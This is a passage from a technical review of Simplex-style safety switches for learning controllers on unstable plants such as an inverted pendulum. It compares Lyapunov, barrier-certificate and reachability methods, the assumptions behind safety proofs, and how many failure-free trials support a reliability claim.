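$$|z|=A\left(2e^{-\lambda\tau}-1\right)-\frac{w}{\lambda^2}-e.$$

For a cart that can accelerate at 4 m/s², $A$ corresponds to 23 degrees. A 20 ms delay lowers the threshold to about 19 degrees, and a sideways force on the tip equal to a tenth of the rod's weight lowers it further, to about 14. Errors of half a degree in angle and 5 degrees per second in angular velocity lower it to 12. At the pendulum study's angle limit of 5.7 degrees, the rod could then be falling at no more than 28 degrees per second, a quarter of what the box allows.

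### The ends of the rail

Recovering from near the edge of the strip takes a long time. If $z$ starts at 90% of its limit, the 0.5-metre rod needs half a second of full push. In that time, a cart accelerating from rest at 4 m/s² travels 54 cm, which may be more than the length of a laboratory rail.

Yoshida and Matsumoto derive the limit that the rail imposes. Let $R$ be the largest distance the cart may move from the centre. The combination

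$$q=r+\frac{\dot r}{\lambda}+Lz\qquad\text{obeys}\qquad\dot q=\lambda(q-r).$$

This equation has the same form as the one for $z$, with the cart's position in place of its acceleration. Once $q$ reaches $R$, the cart cannot move far enough past $q$ to bring it back. The recoverable set is therefore at most $|q|<R$, and it is that large only if the motor can place the cart anywhere on the rail instantly.

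Their own controller needs a finite response time $T$ to move the cart, which reduces the largest recoverable lean of a motionless rod by a factor of $(1+\lambda T)^2$. On their laboratory pendulum, with an $L$ of 26.5 cm and 20 cm of travel on each side, the limit falls from an ideal 43 degrees to about 11. A first controller swung the rod up from below, and to leave a margin, the balancing controller took over only when the state was within 80% of its calculated region. The rod stayed up and the cart stayed within its 20 cm, even after someone patted the rod with a finger.

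The pendulum study does not give the rail's length, but its network accepts cart positions up to 50 cm from the centre, and the rail may end there. This example assumes that it does, and starts at the corner of the full four-dimensional box, where the cart is 10 cm from the centre and moving outwards at 20 cm/s, while the rod leans and falls in the same direction. The linear equations then require the following accelerations.

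| Equivalent rod length $L$ | Endless rail | Rail ends at ±50 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 4.1 m/s² | 8.5 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 5.4 m/s² | about 150 m/s² |
| 1 m | 7.2 m/s² | recovery is impossible |

For the 0.5-metre rod, $q$ is 42 cm in this corner, so the state passes the rail test, and with a 6 m/s² motor it also passes the strip test. The rod still can't be saved, because the cart has to accelerate towards the end of the rail and then brake before it gets there, and neither test includes the braking. So checking each condition separately can miss failures, just as checking each variable separately can. A designer who wants the true boundary in all four variables, for a particular safe controller and with all the motor's imperfections, needs a numerical method.

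### Lyapunov ellipsoids

The oldest of these methods looks for a function that measures how far the plant is from its operating point and that always decreases under the safe controller. Such a function is called a Lyapunov function. The usual choice is quadratic,

$$V(x)=x^{T}Px,$$

where $x$ contains the four state variables and $P$ is a symmetric matrix chosen so that $V$ is positive everywhere except at the operating point, where it is zero. Adhikary and Dey require $V$ to fall by at least a fraction $\alpha$ in every sampling interval:

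$$V(x_{k+1})-V(x_k)\le-\alpha V(x_k).$$

For the linear model $x_{k+1}=(A_d-BK)x_k$, with the safe controller's gains in $K$, this comes down to a condition on matrices alone:

$$(A_d-BK)^{T}P\,(A_d-BK)\preceq(1-\alpha)P.$$

($A_d$ is the matrix of the linear model, to keep it apart from the ratio $A$ above. The sign $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left is never negative as a quadratic form.)

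The states with $V(x)\le1$ form an ellipsoid, and the safe controller keeps the state inside it because $V$ only decreases. The ellipsoid must also lie within the physical limits. Every state in the ellipsoid satisfies a limit of the form $|c^{T}x|\le b$ when $c^{T}P^{-1}c\le b^2$. The designer writes one such condition, called a linear matrix inequality, for each of the rail, the rod angle and the motor voltage, and a standard solver finds the largest ellipsoid that meets all three. The solver can choose the safe controller's gains $K$ at the same time.

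The number $\alpha$ also determines how quickly the system must recover. Adhikary and Dey object that existing designs guarantee only an eventual return, and they derive $\alpha$ from the time allowed for recovery. For example, to shrink all deviations to about a tenth within 50 sampling intervals, $V$ has to fall to a hundredth of its initial value, which requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.09.

The ellipsoid contains states from which the safe controller can recover, so the switch has to act some way inside it. The designer considers every command that the learning controller could give in one interval. If the uncontrolled plant can stretch $\sqrt V$ by at most a factor $\mu$ in that time, and the strongest command can add at most $\beta$, the switch must act at

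$$\sqrt{V}=\frac{1-\beta}{\mu}.$$

The delay formula for the rod has the same structure, with $e^{\lambda\tau}$ as the stretch and $A(e^{\lambda\tau}-1)$ as the push.

This method takes little computation, and at run time the switch only evaluates one quadratic expression. But it restricts the learning controller much more than necessary. *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) gives three reasons. First, the ellipsoid covers only states from which the motor never saturates, although a saturated motor can often still keep the plant from failing. Second, the ellipsoid's shape cuts off recoverable states in the corners, and this gets worse as the number of variables rises. By the paper's figures, a ball inside a box fills 31% of it in four dimensions but only 0.25% in ten. Third, the buffer has to allow for the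 worst possible command at every moment, even when the learning controller is behaving well.

### Barrier certificates

A Lyapunov function proves that the plant returns to its operating point. Safety requires less than this, because the plant only has to stay away from the states that count as failures. A barrier certificate proves this weaker property. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, use a function $B$ that meets three conditions while the safe controller is in charge:

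$$B(x)>0\ \text{ at every unsafe state},\qquad B(x)\le0\ \text{ at every starting state},$$

$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial x}\,f(x,d)\le0\ \text{ for every state and every permitted disturbance } d,$$

where $f$ gives the plant's rate of change. A trajectory that starts with $B\le0$ can then never reach an unsafe state, because $B$ would have to rise on the way. The surface $B=0$ is the barrier, and the states inside it are recoverable.

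For the idealised rod, a simple example is $B=z^2-c^2$, with $c$ below $A$. As long as the safe controller pushes at full force against the fall, $B$ decreases everywhere inside the strip, which proves that $|z|$ never grows past $c$.

Yang and colleagues add a fourth condition for plants that jump between modes with different equations, which is that a jump must not take the plant from the safe side of the barrier to the unsafe side. This condition could suit the pendulum's saturating motor, which has one mode at each limit and one in between.

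To find $B$ for a larger plant, the designer writes it as a polynomial with unknown coefficients. The conditions then require that certain other polynomials are never negative. This is hard to check directly, so a solver looks for coefficients that make each of these polynomials a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. This method may fail to find a valid barrier even when one exists, and the designer may have to try several degrees and settings.

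Rounding errors can also lead such a solver to an incorrect answer. Yang and colleagues therefore use a second program, the logic solver Z3, to check the result by searching for any state that violates a condition. If Z3 finds one, they change the settings and start again. A designer can apply the same check to a barrier from any source.

At each sampling instant, their switch reads the state and the learning controller's current command, then computes all states the plant could reach before the next reading, so it does not need a fixed buffer. The learning controller stays in control only if none of these states is unsafe and all possible states at the next reading lie inside the barrier. Otherwise the safe controller takes over at once. A gentle command near the boundary therefore no longer triggers a hand-over, though a violent one still does.

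Yang and colleagues tried the method on a water tank, with one continuous variable, and a car approaching a stop sign, with two. Neither is as hard as an unstable plant with a weak motor, so their results indicate little about how much of a pendulum's recoverable set a barrier would cover.

### Reachability, computed in advance or while the plant runs

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the plant can reach from a given set of starting states. Programs for this analysis represent the sets with simple shapes such as boxes, and round them outwards so that they don't leave out any reachable state. The method handles nonlinear plants directly, including those with a dead zone or a saturating motor.

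To compute a recoverable set this way, the program has to follow the safe controller for an unlimited time, because nobody knows in advance how long a recovery will take. The outward rounding accumulates, and Yang and colleagues warn that the computed set may keep growing even when the real one stays small. The designer then has to treat many recoverable states as unrecoverable. The amount of computation also usually grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the results take up memory. Bak and colleagues cite a nine-variable biological model for which ten short time steps produced 3 megabytes of data.

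Their solution does part of the calculation while the plant is running. The designer first computes a Lyapunov ellipsoid in the usual way. The learning controller may leave this ellipsoid as long as the switch verifies, in every control period, that the safe controller would still bring the plant back. The switch goes through four steps.

1. It reads the state and the learning controller's command.
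2. It computes where that command could take the plant within one period.
3. From there it computes where the plant could go under the safe controller over a short time.
4. It keeps the learning controller in charge if no state on the way breaks a limit and the whole set ends up inside the ellipsoid.

The short horizon is enough because the ellipsoid covers everything that happens after the return. Keeping the horizon short also prevents the rounding errors from building up.

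The calculation has to finish before the next command is due. Bak and colleagues track a single box around the possible states and bound how fast each face could move outwards. To do this, the program uses a function, supplied by the designer, that bounds the rates of change within any box. It advances the faces by one step, checks the rates again and repeats until it has covered the required time. It then halves the step size and starts over, and continues this way until the next command is due. A slow computer therefore still gets a valid answer, but a coarser one that leads to more hand-overs.

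Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, compared this design with the ellipsoid alone on a four-variable pendulum with a saturating motor and reported that the usable region was 227% larger. The 2016 journal version, under the same title, more cautiously describes the region as "over twice as large", so 227% may be the ratio of the two regions rather than the increase. Their 2014 slides give 247% as the largest possible improvement, estimated by simulation. On either reading, the method reached more than nine-tenths of the region that simulation marked as recoverable. For the journal version, they also ran the calculation on ARM processors and small AVR microcontrollers, which suggests that it does not need a powerful computer.

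Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues also combine the two kinds of calculation. They start from a known recoverable region and use reachability analysis to extend it, both at design time and during operation.

### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the three methods with plain simulation from a grid of starting states, which many engineers would try first.

| Method | Recoverable states it gives up | Computing cost | Number of state variables |
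|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov ellipsoid | Many, and more in higher dimensions | One optimisation in advance, almost nothing at run time | Scales well for linear plants |
| Barrier certificate | Depends on the polynomial, potentially few | A larger optimisation in advance, plus a short reachability check at run time | Yang and colleagues cite a case with 10 |
| Reachability in advance | Few over short times, possibly many over long ones | High, usually exponential in the number of variables | Small systems in most cases |
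| Ellipsoid with real-time reachability | Few on the pendulum | A calculation in every control period | 4 on the pendulum; Yang and colleagues cite another online algorithm that handled 30 |
| Simulation from a grid | None on purpose, but it may include unrecoverable states | Exponential in the number of variables | 4 is easy, 11 is hopeless |

The last row follows from simple arithmetic. A pendulum with four variables and 100 values for each has 100 million starting states, which a computer can simulate in under two minutes at a microsecond each. Bak and colleagues calculate that the same grid for an 11-variable plant would take 317 million years. A one-hour limit would allow only about seven values per variable, which for an angle means steps of about 51 degrees.

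For a pendulum, the ellipsoid is a sensible first step. It gives a region that the designer can trust as long as the model holds, and the real-time method can start from it if the learning controller needs a larger region. A barrier certificate makes more sense when the plant's nonlinearity matters close to the operating point and its equations are polynomials or can be approximated by them.

The more important difference is between proven and estimated regions. If the model is correct, every state in a proven region is recoverable, though the region may be smaller than necessary, which reduces performance. A region estimated from simulations can leave out recoverable states or include unrecoverable ones. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) compares the three kinds of region for an inverted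 pendulum and labels the simulated one "unverified".

The gaps between grid points matter on an unstable plant because small differences in starting state grow quickly. If two starting states of the 0.5-metre rod differ by a tenth of a degree in $z$, they are more than 8 degrees apart after one second under identical commands. Close to the boundary, where the switch has to act, a successful recovery from one grid point is therefore weak evidence about neighbouring states.

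A learned estimate has the same weakness and may have another. The predictor that Sazonov and colleagues suggested would learn from the safe controller's operation, but a safe controller that works well spends nearly all its time close to the upright position. Its record contains few states near the boundary and, if the plant never fails, none from beyond it. The predictor would therefore have to extrapolate in the region where the limits belong. Even an average accuracy of 99% would be weak evidence that the limits are safe, because the errors probably cluster at the boundary and a learning controller that tries everything will eventually reach the states where the predictor is wrong.

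An estimated region can still be useful as a candidate to be checked. The designer can fit a function to simulated recoveries and then use a program such as Z3 to check that it meets the barrier conditions. Alternatively, a real-time reachability check can confirm each decision to keep the learning controller in charge before it takes effect. Without such a check, only samples support the limits and any claim that the hand-over always comes in time. If the designer enlarges the region while the controller is learning, the new region needs the same kind of check.

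## What a safety proof covers and what it assumes

Besides proving that a region is recoverable, a safety proof has to show that the plant starts inside the region and that the switch never accepts a command that would take the plant outside it. These two steps take a few lines on paper, but making a real machine satisfy their assumptions is harder.

### The induction behind the guarantee

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, state the guarantee for a plant that moves in discrete steps, $x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)$, where $x_k$ is the state and $u_k$ the command. Let $b(x)$ be the safe controller's command in state $x$. The recoverable set $R$ contains no failures, and the safe controller never leaves it:

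$$x\in R\;\Rightarrow\;f(x,b(x))\in R.$$

The switch sends the learning controller's command $a$ to the plant only if $f(x_k,a)$ lies in $R$. Otherwise it sends $b(x_k)$.

Suppose the state is in $R$ at step $k$. If the switch accepts the learning controller's command, the next state is in $R$ because the switch has checked that it is. If the switch rejects the command, the next state is in $R$ because the safe controller keeps it there. The same argument applies to every later step, so a plant that starts in $R$ never fails. With disturbances, $f$ gives a set of possible next states, all of which must lie in $R$.

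Because the proof assumes nothing about the learning controller, the Neural Simplex Architecture can retrain its network while the plant is running. While the safe controller is running the plant, the network keeps proposing commands that are never applied, and a training algorithm penalises it for each one that would have taken the plant out of $R$. The rule for returning control to the network affects only how often control passes between the two controllers, because the switch checks the network's first command after the return like any other.

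Phan and colleagues tested the design on three simulated systems: a pendulum on a cart, a rover among obstacles, and an artificial pancreas whose safe controller turns off the insulin pump. The pendulum network was deliberately undertrained, and when run alone it issued an unrecoverable command in 976 of 1,000 runs. They then ran the tandem from 2,000 random starting states. The safe controller took over in 28 of these runs, and the retrained network issued no unrecoverable command when it repeated the 1,000 runs alone. The rover's network also improved, issuing an unrecoverable command in 8 of 1,000 runs, down from 100.

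They also compared two ways of training a pendulum network from scratch. In one, the safe controller's command replaced each unrecoverable command, and the algorithm learned only from the replacement. The finished network issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. In the other, the algorithm learned from the rejected command itself, with a penalty, and the finished network issued none. So a switch that only corrects commands may produce a network that cannot run without it. (The genetic algorithm of Sazonov and colleagues does penalise hand-overs.)

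These experiments provide more evidence about learning than about safety. The switch apparently predicts each step with the same equations that the simulator uses, so the experiments could not reveal a wrong prediction. Phan and colleagues also assume that both controllers have access to the full state, and they leave differences between the model and the plant to future work.

### SOTER and the 34 crashes

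On a real computer, the switch and the safe controller run at intervals, and decisions take effect after a delay. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) includes this timing in the proof. SOTER is a programming framework for robots that generates the switch from the programmer's description of a tandem. Let $\Delta$ be the switch's period, $\phi$ the set of safe states, and $\phi'$ a smaller set in which the learning controller may take over again. The safety theorem has three main conditions.

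1. The switch runs every $\Delta$, and each controller runs at least once in that time.
2. From any state in $\phi$, the safe controller keeps the plant in $\phi$ forever.
3. From any state in $\phi'$, the plant stays in $\phi$ for at least $2\Delta$, whatever commands it receives.

The switch hands over to the safe controller if any sequence of commands could take the plant out of $\phi$ within $2\Delta$. The check has to cover two periods because a full period may pass before the next check and almost another before the safe controller runs. If one check passes and the next one fails, the plant is certain to stay in $\phi$ for one more period. The safe controller runs at least once in that period, and from then on the second condition applies.

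For an unstable plant, the second condition means that $\phi$ must be the recoverable set. The look-ahead also limits the switch's period. For the half-metre rod of the previous section, no switching limits are safe if the learning controller can push the wrong way for 156 ms, so the switch's period must be shorter than 78 ms. Desai and colleagues' example program for their drone runs the switch every 150 ms.

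The drone patrols a simulated city and has three tandems, for planning a path, following it and managing the battery. Desai and colleagues planted bugs in the untrusted path planner, so that some of its paths led through obstacles. For path following, they used the PX4 autopilot's standard controller, which is fast but had overshot and hit obstacles in their trials. Its backup was a slower controller that they generated with a reachability tool. The battery tandem lands the drone when the worst possible command could use up the charge needed for landing. A second theorem extends the guarantee to the whole system if each tandem meets its conditions. The obstacles were fixed and known, there was no wind, and Desai and colleagues assumed that the state estimates were accurate within known bounds.

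On a short test course, the drone took 10 seconds with the autopilot alone, 14 with the tandem and 24 with the safe controller alone. In the main test, it flew between random points for 104 hours and covered about 1,500 km. The untrusted parts were in control more than 96% of the time. The safe controllers took over and avoided a possible failure 109 times. The drone also crashed 34 times. According to Desai and colleagues, the switch had handed control to the safe controller in every crash, but the computer did not run that controller in time for the drone to recover.

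If the crashes are in addition to the 109 successful take-overs, as the wording suggests, about one hand-over in four failed. The system had a formal safety guarantee but crashed roughly once every three hours of flight.

The crashes do not refute the theorem, because its first condition, that each program runs exactly on schedule, did not hold. Desai and colleagues used the timers of an operating system that does not guarantee this. Their framework includes a tool that tests the software under many schedules, but only ones that obey the timing rules, so it probably could not have found the problem.

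The proof still shows that the drone would have stayed in $\phi$ if the safe controller had run on time and the other assumptions had held. It also narrows the search for the cause, since a crash can only come from a broken assumption or a mistake in the proof. The planted bugs and the aggressive autopilot don't explain the crash on their own, because the tandem controller should have handled both.

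Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes, but they did not test this or report any measured delays. One late start in four hand-overs is a high rate for a timing fault, and the computer may have been busiest in the situations that required a hand-over. If so, a delay measured during quiet flight would have been much shorter than the delay at a hand-over.

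*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, the 2025 work with a rotary pendulum, separates the two sides more strictly. The switch and the safe controller have their own processor core and a real-time operating system, while the neural network runs under Linux. In 10,000 measurements, the round trip through the network took between 0.3 and 3.98 ms, which leaves a margin of only 0.02 ms in the 4 ms control period. A late command is not dangerous here, because the switch checks for a fresh one and can hand over to the safe controller if there is none.

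### A test or monitor for each assumption

Timing is one of several assumptions in a tandem proof, and engineers can check each of them separately.

| Assumption | Test before operation | Monitor during operation |
|---|---|---|
| The plant moves as the model predicts, within a known error | Drive the plant hard near the switching limits and compare its motion with the predictions | Compare each prediction with the next measured state |
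| Disturbances stay within their bounds | Apply measured pushes up to the bound | Estimate the disturbance and hand over before it reaches the bound |
| The state estimate is accurate enough | Compare it with an independent instrument, including during fast motion | Compare redundant sensors and watch the corrections made by the Kalman filter |
| The switch and the safe controller run on time | Measure the delay from sensor to motor with the computer under full load | Use a separate hardware timer that detects a missed turn |
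| The actuator delivers the commanded force | Measure the force at all relevant speeds and supply voltages | Compare the commanded and measured motor current |
| The code follows the mathematical rule | Run the code and the rule on the same states, especially near the limits | Run a second, independently written switch |
| Commands stay within the range that the proof considers | Send missing, delayed and absurd commands | Clip every command before it reaches the plant |

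Only the last assumption concerns the learning controller. Desai and colleagues point out that their theorem requires the set of possible commands to be known, but not how the learning controller chooses among them.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, built a monitor for the first row. They write the plant as

$$\dot x=Ax+Bu+\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ contains everything that the known linear model leaves out. A damaged cart wheel, for example, increases friction and adds a term proportional to the cart's velocity. The monitor calculates a smoothed value of $\sigma$ from the measured states and the commands. It works even if the learning controller's commands are wrong, because it takes into account what the plant was told to do. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the safe controller takes over, even if the state is still well inside the switching limits.

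Smoothing delays this monitor's response to a sudden change. The proof by Wang and colleagues assumes known bounds on $\sigma$, a minimum time between physical failures, and no sensor or actuator failures. A faulty sensor would distort both the monitor's estimate and the state that the switch and the safe controller use. An independent measurement is the best protection, though it adds cost and weight.

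### A verified racing car with faulty distance readings

An experiment without a tandem shows most clearly how bad sensor data affects a formal guarantee. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained neural networks to steer a model racing car through a hallway with a right-angle turn. Each network's only input came from a lidar, which measures the distance to the walls with laser beams. The researchers then tried to prove that each network, without a safe controller or a switch, would keep the car at least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds.

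The proof tool Verisig computes all positions the car could reach in a model of the car, the lidar and the hallway. A full lidar scan has 1,081 beams, but the tool could handle only about 40, so the networks for the road tests used 21. The tool verified seven of the 12 networks that Ivanov and colleagues tested on the road. It stopped without a result for the other five, which does not mean they were unsafe.

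Each network then drove the real car ten times in two versions of the hallway, one unmodified and one in which Ivanov and colleagues had covered most of the reflective surfaces. These surfaces can deflect a laser beam so that the lidar registers open space instead of a wall. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is a weaker requirement than the 30 cm in the proof.

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
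|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| All 12 | 109 of 120 (91%) | 76 of 120 (63%) |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the real hallway resembles the model. The comparison in the table supports this only weakly, since the networks without a proof did about as well as those with one. In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm mattered much more than verification. All six networks trained with the TD3 algorithm were safe in nine of ten runs, including the one that Verisig could not verify. The six networks trained with an older algorithm, DDPG, were safe in only 22 of 60 runs. Two of these six had been verified, and one was safe in none of its ten runs and the other in two.

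Crashes happened even with the surfaces covered, because some faulty readings remained. Ivanov and colleagues produced similar crashes in simulation by removing five beams near the turn. They tried to train a network to cope with such faults but did not succeed.

Waite, Robey and colleagues later included the faults in the model (*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, 2023). They trained a classifier on 115 recorded runs of the car to predict which beams would fail at each position. A second network, the "denoiser", repairs the scan before it reaches the steering network. With both in place, they verified one of the earlier TD3 networks for a 20 cm range of starting positions. They report that the proof took nearly three years of computing time across more than 8,000 separate calculations.

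The guarantee now covers faulty readings, but only those that the classifier produces. Waite and colleagues used all 115 runs for training and kept none for testing, so they compared simulated crash rates with real ones. With the fault model they chose for the proof, the simulated car was safe in 92% of runs with the verified steering network and no denoiser, close to the nine out of ten on the road. Their four other fault models gave 74% to 80%, but ten real runs are too few to show which model is right. For a steering network that had crashed in all ten real runs, the chosen model predicted 29% safe runs. The steering command calculated from a modelled scan was usually close to the one from the real scan, but sometimes differed by the full steering range of 30 degrees. They left tests of the new system on the real car to future work.

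A tandem controller would not necessarily have prevented these crashes. If the switch uses the same lidar, it gets the same false reading of open space where there is a wall and leaves the learning controller in charge. Even a switch that acts in time can't help much if the safe controller then steers by the same faulty scan.

### Tandem proofs on real machines

Some recent work combines tandem proofs with hardware tests. Jäger and colleagues proved that a wheeled robot's safe controllers keep it within one metre of its path. They divided the possible starting states into small cells and calculated, for each cell and each range of path curvature, every position the robot could reach during recovery. As the robot drives, the switch looks up the cells that are safe for the curvature ahead. This takes 0.028 ms on average but 4.13 ms in the worst case they measured, so an engineer who plans for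 the average could underestimate the delay by a factor of about 150.

The equations in this proof treat the commanded speed and turning rate as the robot's actual ones, as though its motors responded instantly. In a simulation of these equations, the switch only had to look one step ahead, as in the induction above. Jäger and colleagues then used a more realistic simulator, which included effects that the equations leave out, to find how far ahead the switch has to look. Experiments on the physical robot confirmed that this lookahead was about right. The real robot's safety therefore depends on both the proof and a number found by experiment. A wheeled robot is also an easier case than a pendulum, because it can usually stop.

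The 2025 rotary pendulum has a weaker formal basis. The induction requires the switch to check the predicted next state before it accepts a command, but this switch acts only after the state has left the ellipsoid of states from which the safe controller can recover. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* acknowledges this, but omits the prediction because computing time was short, the ellipsoid was probably much smaller than the true recoverable set, and the problem "never occurred" in extensive experiments. Without the prediction, the claim that the switch always acts in time rests on experience with the networks and disturbances tested, though the simplification may well be harmless on this pendulum.

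The evidence for the ellipsoid also comes from samples. The researchers simulated recoveries from a grid of points on its boundary, varied the model's parameters by 5%, and found no point from which the safe controller failed. They note that this is not an absolute guarantee.

### How much a proof is worth

The main advantage of a proof is that it covers every possible behaviour of the learning controller. If the motor accepts 256 voltage levels, there are about $10^{24}$ different sequences of ten commands, and testing a million of them per second would take 38 billion years. A correct proof covers sequences of any length, from every starting state in the recoverable set. This is especially valuable for a genetic algorithm, which creates thousands of controllers that nobody will examine.

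A tandem controller also needs a simpler proof than the racing car did, because the proof leaves out the neural network. Ivanov and colleagues had to do a new analysis for each of the car's networks.

The main objection to a safety proof is that it applies to a model, and someone has to think of everything that belongs in that model. The racing car's model contained the walls but not their reflections. SOTER's model included a timing requirement, but the computer did not meet it. Driving the real car revealed the first problem, and simulation with the real software revealed the second. More computing power for the proof would not have revealed either. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly argues that design, testing and verification each provide useful evidence, but none can guarantee that a system will meet only situations its designers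 anticipated. It recommends monitoring the system in operation and allowing the learning controller to act only while the assumptions behind its safety case hold.

For an unstable plant, such a monitor has to act early. If it detects a broken assumption only when the rod is near the edge of the recoverable set, the safe controller may rely on that same assumption during the recovery. Detecting a slow computer or a worn motor during quiet balancing leaves more time and may make it possible to end the experiment in a controlled way.

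Engineers still have to measure how often the assumptions fail. For the drone, a failure probability below one in 1,000 per hand-over would require, among other things, that the safe controller starts too late in fewer than one hand-over in 1,000. Engineers have to measure this rate by counting late starts during hand-overs on the actual computer, under a realistic load, because the theorem cannot provide it.

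## How many failure-free trials are needed

To show with 95% confidence that the safe controller starts too late in fewer than one hand-over in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 hand-overs in a row without a late start. The same calculation works for any kind of failure, but it assumes that the trials are alike and independent, which is hard to achieve with a tandem controller.

### The bound for zero failures

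Let $p$ now stand for the probability that one trial ends in failure. If $p$ is the same in all $n$ trials and no trial affects another, the probability of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The upper confidence bound at 95% is the value of $p$ that would give a clean record only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation holds for small $p$ because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Fifty runs without a failure give an upper bound of 5.8% on the probability of failure per run.

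| Claimed limit on $p$ | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

The 95% confidence measures how hard the test would have been for an unreliable system to pass, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is not the probability that the machine meets the claim. Even a machine ten times better than the claimed limit has a failure during the test about a quarter of the time, and a machine needs to be about 28 times better to have a 90% chance of passing.

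Robotics researchers usually run far fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of hardware trials for robot arms at 10 to 60. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% after 10 trials and 5% after 60. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on robot hands that learn. Among those that state the number of real trials per condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15. Another 19 papers use a real robot but don't state a number.

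Such small samples are often enough to show that a method works, but not that it is safe. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), each trial is a complete run of generating and training a robot controller, and ten successes out of ten give a 95% interval for the success rate of 72% to 100%. This interval is two-sided, so its lower end is slightly below the bound from the one-sided formula above. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for learned controllers whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect. About 45 failure-free episodes show, with 90% confidence, that the failure probability is below 5%.

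The method repeats the test over a grid of sensor and motor noise levels to map where the controller is reliable. Each added noise level is another chance for a bad controller to pass by luck. With a simple correction for this, 90% joint confidence across 100 noise levels requires 135 episodes at each level instead of 45.

### What counts as one trial

The 5.8% bound for the pendulum study is per test run, and Sazonov and colleagues do not say what a test run was. They measured balancing accuracy over 30-second periods. If each of their 50 test runs was one such period, the whole record lasts 25 minutes and is compatible with up to about 7 failures per hour.

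If each test run was a complete optimisation, the record is much longer, because one optimisation contains 52,000 evaluations of single specimens. The number of hand-overs is unknown, but if nearly all of the five random specimens in each generation cause one, 50 optimisations contain at least 125,000 hand-overs.

| Reading of the 50 test runs | Amount of testing | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
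|---|---|---|
| 30-second balances | 25 minutes | 7 failures per hour |
| Complete optimisations | 50 optimisations | 5.8% per optimisation |
| The same, counted by evaluation | 2.6 million evaluations | 1.2 in a million per evaluation |
| The same, counted by hand-over | 125,000 hand-overs (estimate) | 2.4 in 100,000 per hand-over |
| The same, counted by time spent on resets | 3,600 hours | 1 failure per 1,200 hours of resets |

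The last four rows describe the same experiments, so counting in smaller units does not add evidence. The row for evaluations is valid only under the added assumption that the evaluations are independent of each other.

### When trials repeat each other

The evaluations in one optimisation are not independent. Specimens inherit their weights from the previous generation, so as the population converges, thousands of them may reach the switching limits at nearly the same position and speed. If the safe controller can recover from there, further hand-overs at that point add almost no information about whether it can recover from other states.

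Suppose one optimisation in 20 drifts towards controllers that reach the limits unusually fast, and 1% of the evaluations in those optimisations fail. The chance that 50 optimisations include none of these is $0.95^{50}$, or 7.7%, so 50 optimisations without a failure do not rule out this scenario at 95% confidence. Yet the average failure probability would be 1 in 2,000 per evaluation, more than 400 times the bound in the table. The bound of 5.8% per optimisation is still correct, provided the 50 optimisations were independent.

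A model that Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, take from earlier work makes the effect easy to calculate. Let $c$ be the probability that a failure follows directly after another failure. For small $p$, the model gives a clean record of $n$ trials a probability of about $e^{-(1-c)pn}$, so the bound becomes

$$p_U\approx\frac{3}{(1-c)\,n}.$$

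If failures come in bursts of ten on average, $c$ is 0.9 and the bound is ten times higher than for independent trials. A failure-free record puts an upper bound on how often bursts begin, but their length has to be estimated from other evidence.

On a real pendulum, a loose coupling or a misaligned sensor could cause such a burst. Gao and colleagues warn that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. They count an episode of 1,000 time steps as a single trial, and for correlated trials they recommend statistics that treat the whole task, run or site as the unit. Independence is easier to arrange in a simulation, where GS and colleagues start every episode from a newly drawn state with new noise. Resetting the hardware moves the cart back to the middle of the rail, but it doesn't cool the motor or tighten the coupling. Testers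 can spread the trials over many days and several copies of the machine, and check whether the results vary more between days or machines than within them.

Even when trials are independent, each kind of test case has to occur as often in the test as it will in service, as Salako and Zhao point out. For a tandem controller, this includes matching how often the plant reaches the switching limits at different speeds.

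### Stopping, discarding and starting again

A team can also invalidate the calculation by extending the test after a failure. Suppose it plans 2,995 trials to show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, but one trial fails. It then continues to about 4,740 trials, where the bound for a single failure falls below 1 in 1,000. If a second failure happens on the way, it continues to about 6,290. Each bound is correct for a test whose length the team fixed in advance. But a machine whose failure probability is exactly 1 in 1,000 passes the original test 5% of the time, and this rises to 7.6% if the team allows one extension and 9.4% if it allows two. With unlimited extensions, the machine is almost certain to pass eventually.

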